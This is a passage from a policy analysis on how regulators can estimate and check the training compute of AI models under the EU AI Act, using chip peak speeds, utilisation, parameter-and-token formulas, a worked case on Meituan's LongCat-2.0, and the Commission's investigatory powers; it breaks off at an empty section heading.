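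Chips sold under the same product name can also have different speeds. *AscendFHE* (2026), a paper on computing with encrypted data, gives Nvidia's published FP16 peak for the H100 PCIe as 756 trillion FLOP/s, about a quarter below the usual H100 figure of 989 trillion. The PCIe version comes on a standard plug-in card and has a lower power limit.

Figures for Huawei's chips vary at least as much and are harder to trace. *AscendFHE* derives its peak for the Ascend 910B3 from CANN, Huawei's software toolkit. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) gives a higher peak for a chip it identifies only as the 910B. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), on training software for Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 clusters, calculates its figure from the achieved speed and utilisation recorded in training logs. The table also includes the older 910A, with a figure from *SGEMM-cube* (2025),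 and three chips from Google and Amazon for comparison.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 8-bit peak (trillion operations/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v5p | 459 | – | *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* |
| Google TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* |
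| Ascend 910A | 256 | – | *SGEMM-cube* |
| Ascend 910B3 | 295 | 590 (integer) | *AscendFHE* |
| Ascend chip in the Atlas 900 A3 | about 353 | – | *HyperParallel-FSDP* |
| Ascend 910B with 24 cores | 376 | – | *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* |

These differences probably come from the number of cores and the clock speed. A chip's peak is the number of cores times the operations each core performs per cycle times the clock speed in cycles per second. In Huawei's published design, each core multiplies two 16 × 16 matrices per cycle, which takes 8,192 operations. At 1.8 billion cycles per second, 20 such cores reach 295 trillion FLOP/s and 24 cores reach 354 trillion. The 376 trillion would require 24 cores at about 1.9 billion cycles per second. The figure for the Atlas cluster would therefore fit a single die of the two-die 910C, which again raises the question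 of what the developer counted as one chip.

An invoice that says only "Ascend 910B" is not enough to establish the chip's peak speed. If the true peak is 376 trillion operations per second and the developer calculates with 295 trillion, the actual compute exceeds the reported figure by 27%. That error alone uses up nearly all of the 30% allowance.

### Timing the chip instead

An inspector with access to a chip can test its stated peak speed by timing a large matrix multiplication. The product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, and each entry needs n multiplications and about as many additions, so the multiplication takes about 2n³ operations. Dividing that number by the time in seconds gives the chip's speed in operations per second.

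*Democratizing AI* timed the multiplication of matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, which takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations. An Nvidia A100 sustained 280 trillion FLOP/s, 90% of its stated peak of 312 trillion, so each multiplication took a quarter of a second. One die of the AMD chip sustained 125 trillion, only 65% of its stated peak. For Nvidia's GH200, which combines an H100-type GPU with a conventional processor, the paper cites Nvidia's own measurement of 813 trillion, or 82% of the peak.

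The matrices have to be large because small ones can leave the chip waiting for its memory. *SGEMM-cube* calculates that the Ascend 910A must perform about 213 operations for every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units supplied with data, compared with about 153 for an A100 and 295 for an H100. In a 16-bit format, multiplying n × n matrices moves at least 6n² bytes (two matrices in and one out, at two bytes per entry), which leaves n/3 operations per byte. On the 910A, a test with matrices much smaller than 640 × 640 would therefore measure memory speed instead of peak arithmetic speed. At 32,768 × 32,768, there are more than 10,000 operations per byte, far more than any of these chips needs. The test should also run long enough for the chip to heat up, since chips lower their clock speed to stay within their power limit.

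A timing test can show that a stated peak is too low, but it can't easily show that one is too high. If a chip sustains 500 trillion FLOP/s, its peak can't be 400 trillion. If it sustains 260 trillion, a stated peak of 400 trillion may still be correct, since the AMD die fell equally far short of its peak. Slow software may also cause the shortfall. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* compares several ways of multiplying matrices on a 910B but omits Triton-Ascend, a version of a popular programming tool, because it is currently far slower than Huawei's own library. An inspector who used familiar tools on an Ascend chip could easily underestimate its peak.

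For Trainium, *AccelOpt* (2025) instead calculates the shortest time in which the chip could do a task, given how fast it can move data and do matrix and other arithmetic, and compares this with the measured time. These speed limits come from hardware specifications, so a task that runs at 60% of the calculated maximum speed doesn't confirm them. If a task finished in less than the calculated minimum time, that would show that at least one specification was too low.

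Such tests are easy to run on a rented TPU or Trainium but not on an Ascend. Research on Ascend chips mostly compares different software and takes Huawei's peak performance figure as given. Any chip tested must be the same variant as those in the declared cluster, which is hard to guarantee when the developer chooses the sample.

If a measured maximum replaces H in the formula, U must be a fraction of that same maximum. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that its H100s averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s during training. This is 56% of Nvidia's stated 989 trillion, but 70% of the 794.5 trillion that a handbook for engineers gives as the highest speed an H100 can actually reach. Multiplying either percentage by its own maximum gives the right answer, but multiplying the 70% by 989 trillion would make the estimate 24% too high.

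### What utilisation measures

The European Commission defines U as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". This phrase is confusing because monitoring tools use "GPU utilisation" to mean the share of time that a chip is busy. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that this share can stay high while the chip waits for its memory. If the developer in the 10,000-chip example used 95% from a monitoring tool instead of 40%, the estimate would rise from 8.3 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

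Research papers usually report model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the number of tokens the chip processes per second, times the operations the model needs per token, divided by the chip's peak operations per second. Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations. The backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. MFU excludes these repeated calculations because the chip does them only to save memory.

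If the chips repeat the entire forward pass, they perform four units of work for every three the model requires. A counter of all executed operations would then show about 53% utilisation for a run with 40% MFU, and an estimate based on that counter would be a third too high. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers need not count recomputed activations, so MFU is the appropriate measure for the EU's threshold. An auditor who takes a utilisation figure from a chip's monitoring counters needs to find out how much recomputation it includes. Developers with little memory per chip tend to recompute more, so a correction that suits one chip may not suit another.

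MFU figures also depend on how operations are counted. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts 57.9 billion operations per token for a model with eight billion parameters. Of these, 12.9 billion are for attention, the mechanism that compares each token with the ones before it. That count includes comparisons with later tokens, which a language model doesn't need. *HyperParallel-FSDP* leaves those out, which roughly halves the attention part. By its method, the eight-billion-parameter model would need about 51.5 billion operations per token, and a reported MFU of 40% would become about 36%.

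The *Format-Aware Fusion* paper also divides by the chip's peak in BF16, a 16-bit format, even for runs that do much of their arithmetic in 4 bits. This is sensible for comparing training speeds, but an inspector who multiplied the result by the chip's 4-bit peak would overestimate the compute several times over.

Tools for different chips can also disagree. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) is a benchmark that calculates MFU from recordings of training runs. For GPUs, it divides by the full duration of a training step, but for TPUs, it takes operation counts recorded by Google's XLA compiler and divides by only the time the chips spent on those operations. If a TPU spent 80% of a step on them and ran at half its peak during that time, the benchmark would give 50%, but the correct figure for the Commission's formula is 40%.

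An auditor can avoid most of these problems by recounting the operations. *ForgeTrain* (2026), on training software developed with AI for Nvidia and Ascend chips, recalculates the operations per token for its Ascend runs instead of trusting the software's own counts. It first tests its formula on a model trained on H100s, where the formula exactly reproduces the known count of 3.207 billion operations per token, and then applies it to the Ascend models.

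### When the peak cancels out

An error in H does not always affect the estimate, because MFU is itself calculated by dividing by the peak. Suppose the chips in the 10,000-chip run each achieved 160 trillion FLOP/s. The developer can report this as 40% of 400 trillion or 20% of 800 trillion, and the formula gives 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP either way. Using the wrong row of the datasheet makes the estimate wrong only when H and U come from different sources, such as a peak from the maker's website and a utilisation figure from the training team.

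An inspector with the developer's logs could use the achieved speed directly instead of multiplying peak speed by utilisation, even for a chip with no datasheet. But the training software calculates that speed from the tokens processed and the operations per token, so the result is an estimate from the model and its data, and it won't reveal whether the developer has misstated either. For an independent check, the inspector needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as a test run of a similar model on the same chips.

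Borrowing a utilization figure from other published runs is much riskier. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had reached more than 50% utilization on 8,192 Ascend chips with Pangu Ultra, a model that uses all of its 135 billion parameters for every token. It reported 30% on about 6,000 Ascend chips for Pangu Ultra MoE, which uses only a small part of its 718 billion parameters for each token. Both figures come from the chips' maker, which had a strong incentive to tune its software well, so customers may get lower utilization.

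Nvidia's chips show a similar spread. The 21% utilization in the *Beam Model Technical Report* amounts to about 470 trillion FLOP/s on each B300. The H100s in *Deep Ignorance* achieved 558 trillion, although their stated peak is less than half the B300's. Beam's model activates only some of its parameters for each token, and the run in *Deep Ignorance* was a small one on 128 chips, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of either chip. But assuming a standard utilization can still produce a large error. The Commission's examples assume 50%, which for Beam's run would give well over twice the actual compute.

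The uncertainty is even larger for LongCat-2.0. Meituan reported a 1.5-fold gain in utilisation, which could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 40% to 60%. If its chips were Ascends with peaks between 295 and 376 trillion FLOP/s, and utilisation was in the usual range of 20% to 60%, each chip achieved between 59 and 226 trillion FLOP/s. The compute would then be uncertain by a factor of nearly four, even if we knew the exact number of accelerator-hours.

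Under the guidelines, developers whose clusters mix chip types should average H across the types, weighted by the number of each, but there is no such instruction for U. Suppose a cluster has 5,000 H100s at 45% utilisation and 5,000 chips with a peak of 353 trillion FLOP/s at 25%. The average peak is 671 trillion FLOP/s and the simple average utilisation is 35%. Multiplying these averages gives a total that is 12% too low, because the faster chips also have higher utilisation. Calculating compute separately for each type and adding the results avoids this error.

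### How the errors combine

Errors in the separate terms partly offset one another if they are independent, meaning that a mistake in one term makes a mistake in another no more likely. The combined error is then the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Suppose the uncertainty is 15% for H, 20% for U, and 5% for the number of chips and seconds together:

√(0.15² + 0.20² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.25

The estimate is uncertain by about 25%, which is within the Commission's allowance. If the uncertainty in H is 30%, as it might be when nobody has confirmed the chip's exact variant, the total rises to about 36%, which exceeds the allowance. An inspector who knows only that U usually falls between 20% and 60% has to use 40% with a relative uncertainty of 50%, which exceeds the allowance on its own.

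The calculation somewhat understates the possible error. If all three errors in the first case are in the same direction, the estimate can be 45% too high, and a developer who wants to stay below a threshold has a motive to round every term down. It is also unclear from the guidelines whether the 30% limit applies to the typical error or the largest one. If 25% is a standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, roughly one estimate in four will be off by more than 30%.

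If the actual compute can differ from the reported figure by 30% in either direction, a model reported at between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be above or below the EU's threshold. The 10,000-chip run falls in this range. Its developer could report 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith, meet the Commission's standard of accuracy, and still have used 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the model.

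## Estimating compute from the model, and comparing the two

An inspector can estimate the number of operations used in training from the size of the model and the amount of training data, without knowing anything about the chip. This architecture-based estimate works equally well for a model trained on Ascends, TPUs or H100s, but the developer supplies nearly all its inputs.

### Six operations per parameter and token

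When the model processes a token, the chip performs one multiply-accumulate for each parameter, which counts as two operations. The backward pass does this twice, once to work out how the parameter should change and once to pass the error back to the previous layer, which makes four more. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model.

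D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. In another of the Commission's examples, the model has 2.6 billion parameters and the dataset has 61 billion tokens, but the developer trained on the dataset 164 times. The model therefore processed about 10 trillion tokens, which took 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. An inspector who saw only the dataset would get a compute estimate 164 times too low.

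The right value of P also depends on the model's design. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The Commission offers the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other designs, it gives a more general rule, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Erben and colleagues adapt the short formula by counting only the active parameters, which are those used for a given token. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters in total and about 48 billion active ones, so using the total would give 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 33 times the estimate from active parameters.

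The factor of six can also change. If a developer freezes part of a model during fine-tuning, the frozen parameters need only four operations per token, because no updates are computed for them. Erben and colleagues suggest a factor as low as 0.16 for BitNet, a design with one-bit parameters, which they get by dividing six by 38.3, the factor by which BitNet reduces the energy per operation. But using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations, and the Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Their other advice, to count the operations the chips actually perform, is safer.

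### The correction for attention

The formula leaves out attention, which involves no parameters and takes more work as the text gets longer.

Its size is easy to estimate for a standard dense model. Each layer has about 12 × w² parameters, where w is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent a token. The forward pass therefore takes 24 × w² operations per token and layer. Attention adds about 4 × w operations for each earlier token, and in a text of n tokens there are n/2 earlier tokens on average, which gives 2 × n × w. Dividing one by the other gives the share that the formula misses:

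extra compute ≈ n / (12 × w)

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. According to Erben and colleagues, Meta trained it mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens and used texts of 131,000 tokens for about 5% of the training. The correction is 4% for the shorter texts and 67% for the longer ones, or about 7% overall. Erben and colleagues compare the short formula's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also about 7% higher.

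A gap like that rarely matters, but it can be much larger for small models or long texts. In *ForgeTrain*, attention accounts for 26.5% of the operations in a 130-million-parameter model trained on Ascend chips, even though the texts are only 4,096 tokens long. With texts of a million tokens, the correction for attention would be negligible only if the model's width were well above 83,000, which is five times Llama's width.

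The Commission's test for when attention can be ignored seems to contain a mistake. It requires the number of parameters, instead of the width, to be well above a twelfth of the text length. Every large language model passes that test, including those for which attention matters a lot.

### What only the developer knows

A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data in advance, so it can make this estimate before training starts and calculate a separate total for each phase.

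An outsider can count a model's parameters if the developer publishes the weights, but the files don't include the number of training tokens. An inspector who obtains that number usually gets it from the company under investigation, in a log that the company's own software produced. Any error in it makes the compute estimate wrong by the same proportion, and the formula gives no way to detect the error. If the chip is unfamiliar, the inspector also can't trust the hardware estimate that would otherwise serve as a cross-check.

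### What counts as training compute

Before adding anything up, the inspector has to know which operations belong in the total. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines give examples on both sides:

| Compute spent on | Counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the model's parameters | Yes |
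| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
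| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |

These inclusions apply to the 10²⁵ threshold. For the lower 10²³ mark, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so one model can have two correct totals.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. Generating the data can take more compute than training on it. For example, a model with 50 billion active parameters might generate 20 trillion tokens, of which the developer keeps 2 trillion. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or two operations per active parameter, so the generation adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model of the same size on the 2 trillion tokens adds 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

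Erben and colleagues wanted to exclude all reusable synthetic data, partly because auditors would struggle to tell which texts in a dataset came from a model. They acknowledged that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission's compromise exempts data that anyone can access, so two developers who do identical work can have different totals if only one publishes the data.

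If a developer merges the weights of three models, each separately trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the Commission's approach gives a total of 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend adding up compute in a similar way when a developer trains models on different data and then merges them, counting any shared base model once. But they would count only the largest model when a developer starts a mixture-of-experts model from existing ones. In this example, that would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP before any further training, and they concede that this could hide compute.

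Harned raised a problem about distillation, the training of a student model on a teacher's outputs. The Commission largely settled it by excluding the teacher's own training from the count, but it didn't exclude running the teacher. For example, a dense teacher with 400 billion parameters might process 10 trillion tokens so that a 50-billion-parameter student can learn from its predictions. The student's training takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the teacher's forward passes take 8 × 10²⁴. Both seem to count under the general rule, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, although the student's training alone is far below it. Erben and colleagues also count these forward passes.

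### Why reinforcement learning complicates the count

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer updates the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model therefore produces much of its own training data, but the short formula counts only the compute used for the updates.

An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP because the program searched through many possible continuations, while training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting only the training would therefore miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would also count the search, because its results depended on the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training another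 model.

Language models don't usually search like this, but they can generate far more text than the developer trains on. If a model with 50 billion active parameters generates 4 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and the developer trains on 1 trillion of them, generating them takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP and training takes 3 × 10²³. An inspector who applied the short formula only to the training tokens would count less than half the total compute.

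Other kinds of post-training use far less compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, a version of Llama that the Allen Institute for AI improved by training it on pairs of better and worse answers. A frozen copy of the model also had to process each pair, which raised the factor from six to eight. The phase used only about 150 million tokens, so it took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of Llama's original training compute. So the inspector can't assume a standard percentage for post-training and has to ask which methods the developer used.

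The Commission also doesn't say whether running the reward model, which scores the attempts, counts as training compute. It excludes the compute used to train the reward model, but the general rule suggests that running it counts. If the reward model is as large as the main model, running it could add up to another two operations per parameter for each token it reads.

An inspector can't easily resolve these questions from hardware records. A model generates text one token at a time, so its chips spend more time waiting for memory than they do in pre-training. Applying the pre-training utilisation figure to the hours spent generating text would therefore overstate the compute. The developer may also generate the text on separate chips of another make, and the inspector would then need separate records for those chips.

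### Comparing the two estimates

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, so that regulators can compare them. The two methods use mostly different inputs, so a mistake in one should show up as a gap between the estimates.

The two methods can also give different results when the estimates are honest. For 23 models in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs.

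Mixture-of-experts models are one reason for such gaps. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), on software for training the open Olmo models, points out that counts of useful operations leave out much of the work these models need. Chips move more data between memories per operation, so they complete fewer useful operations per hour. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model needs half the operations of a dense one, but its chips complete useful operations at 60% of the dense model's rate. It then needs 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%, of the chip-hours. An inspector who applied the dense model's utilisation to those hours would overestimate the compute by two thirds, even if nobody had misreported anything.

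Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. For smaller gaps, the regulator could ask the developer to justify each estimate and disclose its inputs. The tenfold margin allows for large honest errors, but it is too loose to help near a threshold. For example, estimates of 5 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold but differ only eightfold.

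If the gap is small, the regulator still needs a single figure. Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two estimates, in their main text. In their annex they recommend the harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the estimates differ. For estimates of 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10²⁴, which does not. The Commission has adopted neither and requires only one estimate, by any method that meets its 30% margin.

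A more serious weakness of the comparison is that a developer can understate both the training data and the chip time in the same proportion, which leaves the gap between the estimates unchanged. A third estimate from energy use would make it harder to keep all the figures consistent.

The two estimates also agree if the developer calculated utilisation from the model's own token count, because the "hardware" estimate is then just 6 × P × D again. In that case, their agreement is no evidence that either is correct.

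Dividing the architecture-based estimate by the number of chips and the number of seconds they ran gives the speed each chip must have reached, without any assumption about utilisation. If that speed is above the chip's peak, at least one of the declared figures is wrong. A speed below the peak does not show that the figures are right, because the developer could have left some operations out.

### A worked case: LongCat-2.0

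Meituan has published a model card and a technical blog post for LongCat-2.0, but apparently no full technical report like the one for its predecessor, LongCat-Flash. DoNews's report on the *LongCat-2.0* launch says only that the training data exceeded 30 trillion tokens, which is consistent with the model card's more precise figure of 35 trillion. It also says that the number of active parameters varies between 33 and 56 billion from token to token.

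The short formula gives these results:

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ |
| 48 billion | 30 trillion | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 33 billion | 35 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 56 billion | 35 trillion | 1.18 × 10²⁵ |

The model card's figures put LongCat-2.0 less than 1% above the EU's threshold. That margin is within the rounding of "about 48 billion" active parameters, since an average of 47.6 billion, with exactly 35 trillion tokens, would put the model at the threshold.

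The last two rows are outer limits, since tokens can't all use the minimum or all use the maximum. The number of active parameters varies by token because some of the model's experts do no computation and pass tokens through unchanged. LongCat-Flash had the same design, with 18.6 to 31.3 billion active parameters and an average of about 27 billion, according to Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Chat*. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a controller that held the average near that value during training. If LongCat-2.0 worked the same way, its 48 billion is also a setting that the developer chose and logged, and an inspector can't determine it from the list of parameters.

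Several things that the short formula leaves out would raise the total:

- **Post-training.** DoNews describes groups of experts for agent tasks, reasoning and interaction, which Meituan combined by a method called MOPD. If Meituan trained separate models and built their weights into the final one, the Commission would count their training. If they served only as teachers in distillation, it would not. A post-training share like the 20% of DeepSeek-R1 would take even the 30-trillion-token estimate over the threshold.
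- **Long texts.** Meituan trained on hundreds of billions of tokens in texts up to a million tokens long. With ordinary attention, a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 (invented but plausible dimensions) would need about ten times as much compute for attention on each of these tokens as for its 48 billion parameters. For 300 billion such tokens, that would add about 9% to the total. LongCat-2.0 instead uses sparse attention, which compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones, so the real addition is probably smaller. Making the selection also takes work. According to *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), the cost of this step in DeepSeek's earlier method grows with the square of the text length.
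- **Predicting several tokens ahead.** The model has an extra module for this, and the model card doesn't say whether the 48 billion includes it. *ForgeTrain* adds the operations of a similar module separately.

However, the formula overcounts compute if the average of 48 billion parameters includes any from LongCat-2.0's lookup table for short sequences of tokens. The table has 135 billion parameters, but looking up an entry involves no matrix multiplication. On balance, the published figures suggest a total slightly above 10²⁵, but only if the average of 48 billion and the token count are both accurate.

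### The speed each chip would need

DoNews reports a steady rate of more than 1 trillion tokens a day. At 48 billion active parameters, that is 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP a day, or 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole cluster. Divided among 50,000 chips, it comes to about 67 trillion FLOP/s each.

The number of chips is uncertain. The Decoder puts it at more than 50,000, while in April GMT8 Press (2026) cited unnamed insiders who put it between 50,000 and 60,000. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* (xyzlabs) says that Meituan's official material gives no total, and that the chips are commonly identified as Ascend 910Cs only by inference from technical clues. With 60,000 chips, the speed would fall to about 56 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

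The utilization implied by 67 trillion FLOP/s depends on which peak applies. It is 21% if the peak is 320 trillion, roughly that of a single 910C die, but only 8% if the peak is 800 trillion, roughly that of the two-die package. The 21% is at the bottom of the usual range. *HyperParallel-FSDP* reports a similar result for a mixture-of-experts model with 505 billion parameters, which Huawei and Zhejiang University trained on 384 Ascend cards. Each card has two dies, and each die achieved 67.4 trillion FLOP/s, or 19.1% of its peak.

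DoNews describes a cluster of 50,000 cards, which suggests that Meituan's "50,000 chips" are cards rather than dies. A cluster that large could easily be less efficient than one with 384. The figure of 67 trillion FLOP/s also leaves out some of the chips' work. i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips* mentions selective recomputation, which the Commission doesn't count. If every forward pass were repeated, counting that work would raise the figure to 89 trillion FLOP/s, so counting selective recomputation would raise it by less.

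A rough hardware estimate shows that the comparison test is of little use here. At 1 trillion tokens a day, training on 35 trillion tokens takes 35 days. With 50,000 chips and the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, a peak of 320 trillion FLOP/s per chip gives between 9.7 × 10²⁴ and 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a peak of 800 trillion gives between 2.4 × 10²⁵ and 7.3 × 10²⁵. Even the highest figure is only about seven times the architecture-based estimate, so the model would pass the tenfold test with either peak and any utilisation in that range. The two estimates also aren't fully independent, because the 35 days come from the token count.

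The speed check does help identify the correct unit for Meituan's reported training time, which has appeared in its model card as both "millions of accelerator-hours" and "millions of accelerator-days". Two million accelerator-hours would require each chip to run at 1,400 trillion FLOP/s, far beyond the peak of any Ascend chip described above. Two million accelerator-days would require only 58 trillion FLOP/s per chip, and would amount to 40 days on 50,000 chips. "Days" also appears in the model card as it stood in September 2026 and in a Chinese copy of it.

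The published figures are consistent with a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster of Chinese chips of roughly the stated size. They can't show whether the true total is above or below the threshold, which chips Meituan used, or whether the token count is right. The low utilisation calculated from a peak of 800 trillion FLOP per second isn't evidence of hidden training, since idle chips, slow software or counting each die as a chip would explain it just as well.

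They also don't show that Meituan broke any rule. A developer could honestly estimate slightly less than 10²⁵, and Meituan may have notified the Commission without announcing it. The Commission could settle the matter without knowing who made the chips, by asking for the average number of active parameters over the run, the exact number of tokens, the lengths of the texts and a breakdown of post-training.

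## Checking the declaration against outside records

A developer that understates its compute can keep its own figures consistent, but it is harder to make them match a cloud company's bills, an electricity meter and an invoice for chips, because other people keep those records for their own purposes. Such records could help with the 10,000-chip run. Its developer declares 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on 60 days at 40% utilisation on chips with a peak of 400 trillion FLOP/s. With a 30% margin of error, the run could be on either side of the EU's threshold.

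### What the EU can demand

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, even for models far below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the compute, training time and energy consumption. A provider whose model will exceed the threshold must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this and supply the evidence.

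Erben and colleagues recommend that this evidence include the number and type of chips for each phase, the expected utilisation, the number format, and the shortest and longest planned duration. The developer commits to these figures before the run, so an inspector can later compare them with the logs and bills. But a developer that claims to be under the threshold sends no notification, so the inspector has only the technical documentation. If the model is open-source, the developer may not have to keep even that.

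The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a template for this documentation, the *Model Documentation Form*. Developers use it to report training time in days and in "hardware days" for each type of chip, compute in operations, energy in megawatt-hours, the number of training tokens and the total number of parameters. For the 10,000-chip run, the developer would enter 60 days, 6 × 10⁵ hardware days and 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The form's examples of hardware days are for the Nvidia A100 and H100. A developer that followed these examples would have to tell the Commission which chip it used. Meituan has not publicly named the chip it used for LongCat-2.0.

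The form requires too little precision to show whether a model near the threshold is above or below it. It requires only one significant figure for hardware days, so an entry of 2 × 10⁶ could mean anything from 1.5 to 2.5 million. It requires two for compute, so a developer could enter 1.0 × 10²⁵ for any total between 9.95 × 10²⁴ and 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. LongCat-2.0's estimated total of 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP is in that range. The form also has no entry for utilisation or active parameters, so for a mixture-of-experts model an official can't reproduce either the hardware-based or the architecture-based estimate without requesting more information. The form gives national authorities only the order of magnitude of the compute.

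According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, which reproduces the current legal text, the Commission may request the documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. That wording seems broad enough to cover cloud invoices, job-scheduler logs and electricity bills. However, the article lets the Commission request them only from the model's provider, not from cloud companies, chipmakers or electricity suppliers. The Commission therefore couldn't use Article 91 to check the developer's copy of a cloud bill against the cloud company's copy.

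The maximum fine for a false answer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The €15 million alone is about twice Heim and Koessler's estimate of the chip rental cost for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The fine deters a developer from lying only if the Commission might find out, which again depends on records that the developer doesn't control.

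If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. *Article 92* provides for access to the model, including its source code. In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* added that access may extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The regulation doesn't mention the cluster that trained the model, which may be in another country or already in use for other work. The Commission could argue that employee-level access includes the training logs, but the power is meant for examining a finished model.

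### Inspections, and the first requests

The Commission gained the power to inspect business premises in the EU in July 2026, when amendments to the AI Act took effect. Under *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), officials may enter the premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to preserve documents, including training logs it might otherwise delete.

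These powers apply to AI systems, such as chatbots, and not directly to the models inside them. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for a system if the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying model. So the Office could inspect the European premises of a developer that sells its own chatbot, but only as part of an investigation into the chatbot, and it could examine training records only if they were relevant to that investigation. A developer that publishes a model and leaves the applications to others seems to fall outside the inspection power.

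The Commission's powers over general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq reports that some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and that others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and summaries of training data. It does not list training compute among the topics. In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, but said the questions were about safety and security. The Commission hasn't named the companies.

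The European Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These tests could support designating a model based on its capabilities when its training compute remains in doubt.

Audits under American state law may add an outside check, and Illinois's SB 315 is due to require them from 2028. An audit helps a verifier only if the auditor has to examine the compute figure. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own safety policy without seeing any chip-hour records. Also, if the law requires audits only for developers above a compute threshold, a developer that falsely reports a total below the threshold escapes the audit that might have exposed the false report.

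### What a cloud company's records show

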